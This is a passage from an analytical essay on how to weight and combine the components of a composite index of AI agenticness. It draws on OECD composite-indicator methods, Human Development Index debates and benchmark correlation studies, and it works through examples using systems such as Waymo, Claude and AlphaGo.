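4. Multiply each indicator's share of its factor by that factor's share of the explained variation, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

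Patents make up 0.67 of the second factor, which accounts for 0.20 of the explained variation. The product of these two numbers is 0.13, which becomes a weight of 17% after rescaling.

The resulting weights depend on technical choices that few readers of the index would notice. When the Handbook extracted the factors by maximum likelihood, another standard technique, the weight of university enrolment fell from 16% to 2%.

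The deeper problem is that correlation doesn't measure importance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four systems are far too few for a real analysis, but they illustrate the problem. Across the four, efficacy and goal complexity have a correlation of 0.94, while autonomy and generality are negatively correlated. Weights based on the first principal component alone would be 38% for efficacy, 39% for goal complexity, 12% for autonomy and 11% for generality. Autonomy is close to the core of most definitions of agenticness, but it would count for less than a third as much as efficacy because it doesn't rise and fall with the other dimensions. Decancq and Lugo make the same complaint about measures of well-being. The main reason for measuring several dimensions is that they don't all move together, and this method gives the least weight to the ones that don't.

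### Giving each system the benefit of the doubt

Any common set of weights will put some systems at a disadvantage. The "benefit of the doubt" method avoids this by giving each system the weights that suit it best. For system c, it finds the weights that

- maximize w₁x₁(c) + … + wₙxₙ(c),
- subject to w₁x₁(k) + … + wₙxₙ(k) ≤ 1 for every system k in the comparison, including c,
- with no weight below zero.

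This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. The weights don't have to add up to 1. A score of 1 means that under some set of weights, no other system does better. The OECD Handbook notes that the method is politically attractive because no government can complain about its weights, since any others would have given it a lower score.

Here is the result for the levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give their four systems:

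| System | One best set of weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 1/4 on autonomy, 0 elsewhere | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 1/4 on goal complexity, 0 elsewhere | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 1/3 on generality, 0 elsewhere | 1 |
| AlphaGo | 1/4 on autonomy, 0 elsewhere | 0.75 |

AlphaGo can score at most 0.75, because Waymo would still match or beat it on every component if each of Waymo's levels were cut by a quarter. The other three systems tie at 1, even though Claude dominates ChatGPT-3.5. ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 1 because it matches the best system on generality and all the weight can go on that component. A system that already scores 1 also can't raise its score by improving.

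Builders can limit this by requiring every component to contribute a minimum share of a system's score. With a minimum of 20%, ChatGPT-3.5 drops to 0.75 and AlphaGo to 0.47, but Waymo and Claude still tie at 1. With any higher minimum, Claude falls below 1 and Waymo leads alone. The method was supposed to remove the builder's judgement, but the builder still has to choose the minimum, and that choice determines which systems rank first.

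Another option is to turn the individual weights into a common set. Decancq and Lugo describe one proposal that picks the common weights closest to the countries' own best ones. *An automatic-democratic approach to weight setting for the new human development index* also starts with the most advantageous weights. For agents, these common weights would depend on which products were compared. Adding twenty coding agents, for example, would shift the weights toward whatever coding agents are good at.

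### How much the method matters

The OECD Handbook applies five methods to the same Technology Achievement Index data. Patents get 17% of the weight under factor analysis, 11% under budget allocation and 9% under the analytic hierarchy process. The hierarchy process gives 46% of the weight to just two of the eight indicators, technology exports and university enrolment, while factor analysis gives them 23%. These are some of the resulting ranks among the 23 countries:

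| Country | Equal weights | Factor analysis | Benefit of the doubt | Budget allocation | Hierarchy process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Korea | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| Singapore | 8 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Norway | 12 | 9 | 5 | 13 | 16 |
| Slovenia | 23 | 22 | 22 | 23 | 23 |

Korea ranks fifth with equal weights or factor analysis, but second with the hierarchy process, because it scores well on the two indicators that get extra weight under that method. Norway's rank ranges from fifth to sixteenth. Finland is first and Slovenia is last or next to last under every method.

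The two methods that rely on expert judgement produce fairly similar weights and ranks, which is mildly reassuring about both. But averages can hide large differences in judgement. In the Handbook's specimen comparison matrix, patents are twice as important as technology exports, while in the final weights from the analytic hierarchy process, exports have more than twice the weight of patents.

Weights don't always have a large effect on rankings. Chowdhury and Squire found that the weights from their survey barely changed them. Weights matter most when the systems being ranked have different strengths, as a self-driving car and a general-purpose assistant do.

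### Eliciting weights for agenticness

Data-driven methods cannot determine what agenticness means, so the builder has to ask people. The builder should first decide what the index is for. If it will help a regulator set oversight requirements, the weights involve judgements about acceptable risk, and people outside the AI industry should have a say in those. The Handbook similarly says that specialists can weight the indicators within the environmental part of a sustainability index, but that ordinary voters should decide the balance between the economy, society and the environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want industry practitioners, safety researchers and governance bodies to help refine their efficacy grid, and the same groups would be a reasonable start for setting the weights between components. Anyone whose own product is in the ranking should at least disclose that interest.

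Recruiting a large panel is feasible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 79% of them completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The team recruited them through direct invitations, nominations by other participants, a public form and professional networks. Of the 826 people invited directly or through nominations, 20% completed the survey. The study ranked risks, but a similar panel could weight the components of agency. With a response rate this low, a builder would need to check whether those who take part have unusual views.

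The questions should be about trade-offs between concrete systems. One approach is to describe two agents that differ on only two components. Agent A has level 3 for both autonomy and generality, and Agent B has level 4 for autonomy and level 2 for generality. An expert who considers them equally agentic values the step from 3 to 4 in autonomy as much as the step from 2 to 3 in generality. An expert who considers B more agentic can then compare A with a version of B that has level 1 for generality, and so on until the choice flips. The scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) come close to this design. They vary an AI's autonomy while keeping its efficacy, generality and goal complexity the same. This can show whether autonomy matters, and varying a second component against it would also show how much.

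The weights may also depend on whether the builder asks "Which agent is more agentic?", "Which needs closer supervision?" or "Which could do more harm?", so the question should match the purpose of the index. It would also help to include a few pairs in which one agent dominates the other. Anyone who often picks the dominated agent has either misunderstood the task or believes that more of a component doesn't always mean more agency, and a weighted sum can't represent that belief.

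Then there is the question of what to do when experts disagree. Suppose three experts divide 100 points among Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four components:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Waymo's score | Claude's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 3.80 | 3.20 |
| Expert 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Expert 3 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 2.80 | 3.10 |
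| Mean | 23 | 20 | 17 | 40 | 3.20 | 3.17 |
| Median, rescaled to 100 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 45 | 3.09 | 3.18 |

Two of the three experts' weights put Claude ahead, but the mean weights put Waymo ahead because the first expert's weights favor Waymo by a wide margin. The median weights put Claude ahead again. Index builders use both averages. The Handbook's budget allocation takes the mean, while a European index of active citizenship took the median of 27 experts' answers. Repeating the survey until the experts agree might not help, since they may move toward the group without being persuaded.

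The builder could instead calculate the ranking separately for each expert and publish how often each system comes out ahead. Decancq and Lugo describe a related approach, which is to accept a range of weights and rank one system above another only if it scores higher under every set of weights in the range. This leaves some pairs unranked, but in this example the only one would be Waymo and Claude. All three experts' weights put both systems above ChatGPT-3.5, and ChatGPT-3.5 above AlphaGo. A reader who saw the three sets of weights would know that the order of Waymo and Claude depends on how much generality counts.

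## When components are correlated

Even weights that everyone accepts may not work as intended. If two components rise and fall together, they move the total in the same direction, and a third component with the same nominal weight can have little effect on the ranking.

### Double counting

Suppose an index gives a weight of 0.2 to how well an agent uses a web browser and another 0.2 to how well it fills in online forms. If each agent scores nearly the same on both, the index in effect has a single web skills component with a weight of 0.4. This is called double counting, and index builders often respond by dropping one component or reducing the weights of both.

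The OECD Handbook warns against giving indicators less weight just because they are correlated. Its example is from the e-Business Readiness index, which includes the percentage of firms that use the internet and the percentage that have a website. In 2003 the two had a correlation of 0.88. They could measure the same thing, or they could capture different aspects of how firms adopt technology, in which case both deserve full weight. Different measures of one phenomenon nearly always correlate somewhat, so the Handbook suggests setting a threshold above which a correlation counts as a symptom of double counting. But the builder also has to consider what each indicator means.

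For AI agents, browsing and form-filling are probably the same skill measured twice. Permission to send emails and permission to make payments could be just as highly correlated, because deployers who trust an agent with one may usually grant the other. But these two permissions are distinct, because an agent that can spend money can do things that an agent with only an email account can't.

Correlations also depend on which systems are in the list. Across the six systems Presgraves scored, the engaged levels for social and creative agency correlate at 0.89. This is entirely due to Airi, which scores 4 on both. The other five systems all score 1 for social agency, so without Airi the correlation is undefined. The Handbook advises against this kind of analysis when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators, and every table of agency scores published so far has too few systems.

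### Measuring effective importance

A component's effective importance is the share of the variation in the final score that it accounts for. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, define it by asking how much the variance of the score would fall, on average, if everyone had the same value on that component:

importance of xᵢ = V(E(S | xᵢ)) / V(S)

Here S is the final score and V is variance. E(S | xᵢ) is the average score among systems with a given value of xᵢ. If that average rises linearly with xᵢ, the formula reduces to the squared correlation between the component and the score. Otherwise the analyst has to fit a curve.

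Consider three components called planning, tool use and freedom from approval, each standardized to have a variance of 1. Planning and tool use have a correlation of 0.9, and freedom from approval is independent of both. With equal weights, the calculation goes like this:

1. The variance of the sum of the three components is 3 + 2 × 0.9 = 4.8. Dividing the sum by three to get an average wouldn't change any correlations.
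2. The covariance of planning with the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.9, and the same goes for tool use. For freedom from approval it is 1.
3. The squared correlation with the score is therefore 1.9² / 4.8 = 0.75 for planning and for tool use, and 1² / 4.8 = 0.21 for freedom from approval.

| Component | Equal weight | Importance | Adjusted weight | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
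| Tool use | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Freedom from approval | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Freedom from approval needs 1.9 times the weight of each of the other two components for all three to have equal importance. If planning and tool use were perfectly correlated, it would need exactly twice the weight of each, because they would be one component counted twice. The importance figures add up to more than 1 because the variation that planning and tool use share is counted in both of their figures.

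Differences in variance can distort the components' importance even without correlation. In an example from Paruolo and colleagues, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the others, publications explain 78% of the variance in the score, and teaching and administration explain 11% each. Standardizing the components fixes this but doesn't change their correlations.

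Some goals can't be reached without negative weights. Suppose the builder wants planning to explain twice as much of the index's variance as tool use. Even with a weight of zero, tool use explains 81% as much as planning, because the correlation between them is 0.9 (0.9² = 0.81). Reaching the goal would require giving tool use a negative weight about half the size of planning's, and then an agent would lose points for getting better at using tools.

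Effective importance also depends on the systems being compared. If every agent on a list needed approval for everything, freedom from approval would explain none of the variance, although it would matter just as much to what makes a system agentic. An equally weighted average of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels for four systems gives goal complexity an importance of 0.98, efficacy 0.96, generality 0.30 and autonomy 0.27. Four systems are too few to generalize from, but ranking these four by that average would mostly mean ranking them by goal complexity and efficacy.

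### Weights and importance in six published indices

Paruolo and colleagues compared nominal weights with effective importance in six indices. In each index, they used the component with the highest weight as the reference, choosing the most influential one if several tied. For every other component, they calculated how important it should be relative to the reference according to the weights, and how important it actually was. The table shows the component with the biggest gap between the two in each index.

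| Index | Components compared | Ratio of weights | Ratio of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustainable Society Index | "Sustainable world" and sustainable use of resources | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| HDI, 2009 | School enrolment and income | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | Employers' opinions and academics' opinions | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | Performance per academic and articles in *Nature* and *Science* | 0.50 | 0.86 |
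| Index of African Governance | Human development and rule of law | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| HDI, 2010 | Life expectancy and income | 1.00 | 0.93 |

In the 2009 HDI, enrolment explained 81% of the variance and income 84%, although enrolment had only a third of income's weight. The four indicators had an average correlation of 0.74, so they ranked countries similarly, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The 2010 version matched its intended balance well, partly because its three components were meant to be equally important and had similar spreads and correlations.

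In the Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students was the main measure of teaching and carried 20% of the weight, but it explained only 21% of the variance. Employers' opinions had half that weight and explained 54%. A university that hired more teachers because of the formula would have been improving a component that did little to separate it from its rivals.

Paruolo and colleagues then calculated the weights that would produce the intended importance. They left out the 2010 HDI, which was already balanced and isn't a weighted sum. For four of the other five indices, the solution required negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, which had the largest mismatch. Its developers could have fixed it by raising the weight of "sustainable world" from 29% to 41%, cutting the weight of resource use from 29% to 16%, and making smaller changes to the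 rest.

### Searching for better weights

Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, turned this into a general method. A computer tries different sets of weights and looks for the set that minimizes

(t₁ − s₁)² + (t₂ − s₂)² + … + (tₙ − sₙ)²

where t is the share of importance that the builder wants a component to have and s is the share it actually has. Both sets of shares add up to 1. The method recalculates importance for every set of weights by fitting curves, so it also works when the relationship between a component and the score isn't a straight line.

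They also split each component's importance into a part due to its correlation with other components and a part of its own. To isolate the second part, they predict the component from all the others and measure how much of the score's variance the prediction errors explain. In the example above, planning's importance of 0.75 splits into 0.71 from correlation and 0.04 of its own, while all of the 0.21 for freedom from approval is its own. A component like planning, whose importance comes almost entirely from correlation, will stay influential even if the builder cuts its weight sharply.

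The method worked well for the Water Retention Index, which rates how well 4,789 European drainage basins hold water. Its five indicators are only weakly correlated. With equal weights, slope had 31% of the total importance and percolation to groundwater had 10%. Changing slope's weight to 0.10 and percolation's to 0.29, and adjusting the other three, brought each indicator's share to 20%.

The search for weights failed to produce usable results for the Resource Governance Index, which covers how openly 58 countries manage oil, gas and mining. The developers wanted reporting practices to count twice as much as each of the other three components, but the components have correlations of 0.41 to 0.82 with each other. The weights that met this target exactly included 1.30 for reporting practices and −0.46 for safeguards, so better safeguards would have lowered a country's score. When Becker and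 colleagues required positive weights, reporting practices got nearly all the weight and the other three components got about zero. This moved South Africa down 31 places but brought the components' importance only a little closer to the targets.

The Good Country Index failed for a different reason. One of its seven equally weighted components, international peace and security, is negatively correlated with the other six and had just 2% of the total importance. Becker and colleagues take this as a sign that the component is conceptually flawed. That seems too strong for agenticness, because autonomy and generality both belong in the definition even though a self-driving car has a lot of autonomy and little generality. A negative correlation is a better reason to publish the components separately than to doubt one of them, and Paruolo and colleagues also suggest separate publication when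 components involve important trade-offs.

Becker and colleagues see the optimized weights as a way to learn which weights have little effect and which components might be unnecessary, rather than as values to apply blindly. Whether to adjust the original weights depends on where they came from. If experts divided 100 points according to importance, a large mismatch between the weights and the measured importance means that the index doesn't reflect their judgement. But if the experts compared concrete pairs of agents and said which trade-offs they considered fair, the weights already express those trade-offs. Changing the weights to equalize importance would override the experts' judgement because of which products happen to be on the list. In that case, the builder should keep the weights and publish the importance figures beside them.

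### Whether the HDI adds anything to income

If a composite index correlates closely enough with a simpler measure, people may not need the index. In 1991, the economist Mark McGillivray made this criticism of the HDI. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh (2004), in *Composite Indices of Human Well-being*, report that across 119 countries, the first HDI had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of national income per head, and a rank correlation of 0.89. McGillivray concluded that the HDI was empirically redundant for many groups of countries because it added little information beyond income.

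McGillivray and White later proposed two correlation thresholds for judging an index redundant, 0.90 and 0.70, and tested whether the HDI's correlation with income was significantly below them. The HDI was redundant by both standards. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh admit that the thresholds are arbitrary. The lower one also makes it very easy to call an index redundant, since two measures with a correlation of 0.70 share only about half their variance.

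The HDI's components are also highly correlated with each other. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh recalculated the index with 11 other sets of weights, including one that ignored life expectancy and put 0.8 on education, and every version had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original. *Is the Human Development Index Redundant?* (Cahill 2005) found that versions with only two of the three components also come very close to the full index. It pointed out that such results could mean either that the HDI is robust, because the choice of weights barely matters, or that it is largely redundant, because the choice of components barely matters either. If builders of an index cite such results as evidence of robustness, critics will probably respond that the index is redundant.

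One reply is that the correlations are much lower among countries at a similar level of development:

| Countries | Life expectancy and education | Life expectancy and income | Education and income |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| High HDI | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| Medium HDI | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Low HDI | 0.06 | 0.39 | −0.04 |

People are more likely to want an index's help comparing countries at similar levels of development than comparing Norway with Niger, and among similar countries the components do carry separate information. The table somewhat exaggerates this because it groups countries by the HDI itself. Among countries with similar totals, one that scores high on income must score lower on something else, which lowers the correlations.

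Another reply is that the HDI is useful because it picks out the countries that are exceptions to the correlation. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), who both worked on the HDI at UNDP, compare Saudi Arabia with the Czech Republic in *Measuring Wellbeing*. Saudi Arabia had about $2,000 more income per person, but the Czech Republic had longer life expectancy, more expected schooling and a much higher HDI. In the 2010 report, 55 countries ranked at least five places lower on the HDI than on income, and 74 ranked at least five places higher. Together they made up about three quarters of the countries in the index. A high correlation can therefore coexist with many differences that matter to the countries concerned. McGillivray and Noorbakhsh add that redundancy matters much less if the purpose of the index is to draw governments' attention to health and education.

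### The general factor in AI benchmarks

Scores on AI benchmarks are correlated in much the same way. The research group Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

In 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal components analysis, which some index builders use to set weights, to the data behind its capabilities index. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to tests as different as graduate-level science questions, code editing and competition mathematics, which is why the analysis calls it general capability. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend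 to do well on others, and they call the common factor g. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes this comparison directly by treating 39 models as test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests.

The second component is more relevant to agenticness. These are the benchmarks with the largest weights in it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
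| OSUniverse | Using a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at agentic tasks than its general capability would suggest, and worse at vision and mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. GPT-5 had the lowest score. The component has three weaknesses as a measure of agenticness. It was only borderline distinguishable from the patterns that random data would produce, it may reflect one company's priorities as much as a general property of AI systems, and it would rate a model as less agentic for being able to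 understand video.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves every score. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve them all at once. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, the correlations could change whenever developers change their priorities, which would also change the effective importance of an index's components.

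### How an agenticness index could end up measuring capability

Someone building an index of agenticness could easily end up measuring general capability by accident. Time horizons are an obvious way to measure goal complexity, and a wide set of benchmarks could serve as a proxy for generality, and computer-use tests for efficacy. Each choice is reasonable, but more capable models tend to score higher on all three.

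Suppose these three test-based components have correlations of 0.73 with each other, like Epoch AI's benchmarks, and the fourth component, autonomy, depends only on what the deployer allows and is independent of the rest. If all four are standardized and equally weighted, each of the three explains 72% of the variance in the index and autonomy explains 12%. The index correlates at 0.94 with the average of the three. Autonomy would need about two and a half times the weight of each of the others to be equally important. If the builder measured autonomy by how often an agent finishes tasks without help, it would probably correlate with capability too, and the index would be even closer to a capability ranking.

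Some correlation is legitimate. Shavit and colleagues define agenticness partly by the complexity of the goals a system can achieve, so a system that can't achieve much shouldn't score high. The builder needs to find out whether the index measures anything beyond what a system can achieve.

The most direct test is to deploy one model twice, first as a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and then as one that executes them without asking. The model's capability is the same in both, so any difference in the score comes from the other parts of agenticness. The next step is to keep the permissions fixed and swap in a weaker model. If swapping the model changes the score a lot and changing the permissions hardly affects it, the index is mostly measuring capability.

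Builders can also compare the index with an independent capability score across many systems. However, Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations, because models from very different years rank similarly on almost any test. METR's time horizons, for example, go back to a 2019 version of GPT-2. A fairer comparison would use systems released within a few months of each other, for the same reason that the HDI's defenders look within groups of similar countries. Builders could then use Becker and colleagues' method to predict each component from the capability score and check whether the prediction errors still explain much of the index.

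Finally, someone should examine the systems whose agenticness rank differs most from their capability rank. A highly capable model with no permissions should rank lower on agenticness than on capability, while a mediocre model that controls a company's bank account should rank higher. If the index doesn't separate such cases, a regulator could just use a capability score.

### Capable systems that wait for a prompt

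Presgraves argues that capability and agency are separate, since a very capable system may still do nothing until someone prompts it. He describes time horizons and self-directed agency as "orthogonal by construction". ChatGPT, for example, runs on GPT-5.5 Pro, a highly capable model, but does not score above level 2 on any component.

This shows that the two concepts are different, but they could still be correlated in practice. Income and life expectancy are different concepts, yet their correlation across countries is 0.79. Capability and agency could become as strongly correlated if developers usually turn their best models into agents and leave weaker ones as chatbots. Some of Presgraves's tests also require capability. For example, Level 3 for goal formation requires a system to adapt its subgoals as it pursues an objective, which a weak model would struggle to do.

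The argument does give builders a good reason to keep autonomy in the index even if it is highly correlated with capability, because the correlation would depend on what companies choose to release. After a safety scare, a company could require approval for everything its strongest model does without making the model any less capable. An index that had dropped autonomy as redundant would not show the change.

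## Combining components into one score

After setting the weights, the builder needs a rule for combining the weighted components. The usual rule, a weighted sum, lets a high score on one component fully offset a low score on another. The degree to which a rule allows this is called its compensability.

The OECD Handbook describes two hypothetical countries, one that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another that scores 6 on all of them. Both average 6, although living conditions in the two would be very different. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, gives the first country 2.14 and the second 6.

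### A family of averages

The arithmetic and geometric means both belong to a family called power means:

M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ. With p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and takes the reciprocal of the result. As p falls further, the lowest score counts for more, and the total approaches that score.

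Suppose an agent is at level 3 on four equally weighted components and then loses some generality. The table shows the level of autonomy it would need to keep an overall score of 3.

| Rule | p | If generality falls to 2 | If generality falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 6 | No level is enough |
| Lowest score | −∞ | No level is enough | No level is enough |

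Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales stop at 5, so under the harmonic mean, extra autonomy alone couldn't make up for losing even one level of generality.

A builder could use the same example to choose p. If experts say that level 4 autonomy makes up for the drop in generality from 3 to 2, their judgment fits an arithmetic mean. If they say it takes level 5, p is about −0.5. Both results assume that the experts consider the two components equally important and the steps between levels equal.

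A lower p also increases the reward for improving low scores. In the Handbook's example, adding one point to a low score raises the lopsided country's geometric mean by 19%, while an extra point raises the balanced country's by only 4%. This gives a government with bad schools a good incentive to improve them. It makes less sense for Waymo, which has no reason to give its cars skills unrelated to driving.

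A geometric mean, unlike a sum, reflects Chan and colleagues' point that their four characteristics add more agency in combination. In an equally weighted sum of four components, raising autonomy from level 2 to level 4 always adds 0.5 to the score. In a geometric mean, the same change adds 0.22 if the other three components are at level 1 and 0.64 if they are at level 4.

### Waymo and Claude under different means

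These are the totals for the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile, with equal weights:

| System | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | p = −2 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 3.50 | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.02 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3.25 | 3.22 | 3.20 | 3.18 | 3 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2.50 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 2.35 | 2 |
| AlphaGo | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 1 |

Waymo leads Claude on the arithmetic and geometric means, the two tie exactly on the harmonic mean, and Claude leads for every p below −1. Waymo's score falls faster as p decreases because its generality is only 2, while Claude has no component below 3. ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo stay third and fourth until the last column, where ChatGPT-3.5 ties with Waymo.

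The exact tie depends partly on the arbitrary choice to number the levels from 0. If they ran from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, every score would rise by one, and Waymo would lead on the harmonic mean by 4.29 to 4.21. The two would then tie at a p of about −1.7. Renumbering can't change a ranking by arithmetic mean, because it adds the same amount to every system's average. But it can change rankings by the other means, because they depend on the ratios between scores.

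### Why the HDI switched to a geometric mean

Until 2010, the HDI was the arithmetic mean of a country's scores for health, education and income. UNDP then switched to the geometric mean and changed several indicators and goalposts at the same time.

The main reason for changing the formula was to stop treating the three scores as perfect substitutes. Under the old formula, a drop in health of a given size lowered a country's overall score by the same amount whether its health was already terrible or excellent. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, Rodríguez, who was head of research at the UNDP office that produces the index, gives the example of a country that has just had an HIV epidemic. Such a country should presumably put more emphasis on health, but a formula with fixed trade-offs gives it no reason to.

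Klugman and Kovacevic add that people need a basic level of each capability to benefit from the others, since access to education does little for someone who is starving. But people can make up for some shortfalls. For example, more education or money may help a person partly overcome a disability that affects communication. Klugman and Kovacevic present the geometric mean as a compromise between a plain average and a rule that counts only the lowest score.

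They also give a technical reason for choosing the geometric mean over other compromises. If UNDP doubled every country's health score, the geometric mean would rank the countries as before. With any other power mean, the doubling could alter the ranking by shifting the balance between health and the other components. This holds only for multiplication, so the choice of minimum values can still affect the ranking.

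The switch had little effect on the overall ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.999 between the additive and multiplicative versions. Rodríguez calculates that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

### What a year of life is worth

In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) objects to the trade-offs in the new formula. He argues that it greatly reduced the implicit weight on longevity in poor countries relative to rich ones, and that it valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return.

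The Human Development Index (HDI) implicitly values a year of life expectancy at the extra annual income per person that would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by a year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, that value is $0.51. Ravallion (2011) points out in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* that Zimbabwe could therefore raise its HDI with a policy that increased annual income by $0.52 per person but cut life expectancy by a year. The value is $5.51 in Liberia and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The implied value of a year of life is over 17,000 times as high in the richest country as in the poorest, although average income is only 460 times as high.

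The arithmetic behind this is fairly simple. With r as income per head and L as life expectancy, the 2010 goalposts give these values for a year of life, for small changes:

- Arithmetic mean: r × ln(108,211 / 163) / (83.2 − 20), or about 0.10r
- Geometric mean: r × ln(r / 163) / (L − 20)

Here are the results for three made-up countries:

| Income per head | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic | Value of a year, geometric |
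|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 50 | $21 | $1.36 |
| $10,000 | 70 | $1,028 | $823 |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,141 | $4,772 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about a tenth of annual income everywhere. The geometric mean multiplies that value by the ratio of the country's income score to its life expectancy score. Most countries score lower on income than on life expectancy, so Ravallion finds that switching to the geometric mean lowered the value of a year in all but eight of 169 countries. In the poorest countries, income is barely above the minimum of $163, so the income score is close to zero. A few extra dollars then raise that score by a large proportion, and a year of life looks almost worthless by comparison.

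Rodríguez replies that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning people's opportunities to lead different kinds of lives, rather than welfare. On this view, the 17,000-to-1 ratio doesn't measure what a life is worth. Extra income adds a lot to the capabilities of people who lack food and shelter but almost nothing to those of people in rich countries, so matching a year of life takes far more income in rich countries.

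Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, points out that Rodríguez can't both dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant and defend the new formula by saying the old one had the wrong trade-offs. Ravallion agrees that perfect substitution was a flaw, but says UNDP could have fixed it with Satya Chakravarty's index, which generalizes the old HDI and has less objectionable trade-offs.

In *Recasting Human Development Measures*, Anand (2018) also criticizes the switch. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, Anand believes that an extra year of life should have the same value in rich and poor countries. Under the old formula, each extra year added the same amount to any country's HDI. Under the new one, if two countries have the same life expectancy, an extra year adds less to the HDI of the country with lower income and education scores.

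Ravallion seems to be right about Zimbabwe. Even if income matters a great deal to people near subsistence, it's hard to believe that 52 cents a year expands their opportunities more than a year of life does. But Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's rival indices produce less sensible rankings than the HDI, though their trade-offs are more sensible. Zambrano's earlier paper, *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, found that the methods mostly agree on how countries rank. An index builder who checked only the ranks could therefore easily miss a trade-off as strange as Zimbabwe's.

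A geometric mean can make an AI index very sensitive to small gains near the bottom of a scale. Suppose a builder scores time horizon on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 27 hours and combines it with three other components in an equally weighted geometric mean. If the other components stay the same, doubling an agent's horizon from 1.1 to 2.2 minutes would raise its total score by 70%, while doubling it from one hour to two would raise the score by 4%. Anyone using a geometric mean should calculate a few trade-offs near the bottom of each scale before publishing.

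### When one component is zero

A zero on any component makes a geometric mean zero, as in Chojecki's index. Klugman and Kovacevic defend this property in the HDI by treating the minimums as subsistence values, below which they wouldn't expect a society to survive.

Whether a zero on one component should make the whole agenticness score zero depends on what zero means. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, a system at level 0 for goal complexity has no goal. It would be odd to call that an agent, so a total of zero seems right. But a zero in Chojecki's index can mean only that a system matches a strong baseline, and an agent that plans as well as a good existing system still has some agency.

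Even with a meaningful zero, the jump from 0 to 1 can be a problem. Suppose a capable model has levels of 4, 4 and 3 on efficacy, goal complexity and generality, but its deployer dictates its every action. Its autonomy is 0, so its total is 0, the same as a pocket calculator's. If the deployer lets it do one task by itself, its autonomy rises to 1 and its total to 2.63. The next level of autonomy adds only 0.50. Raters can easily disagree by one level, and here that could decide whether the system scores zero or scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5.

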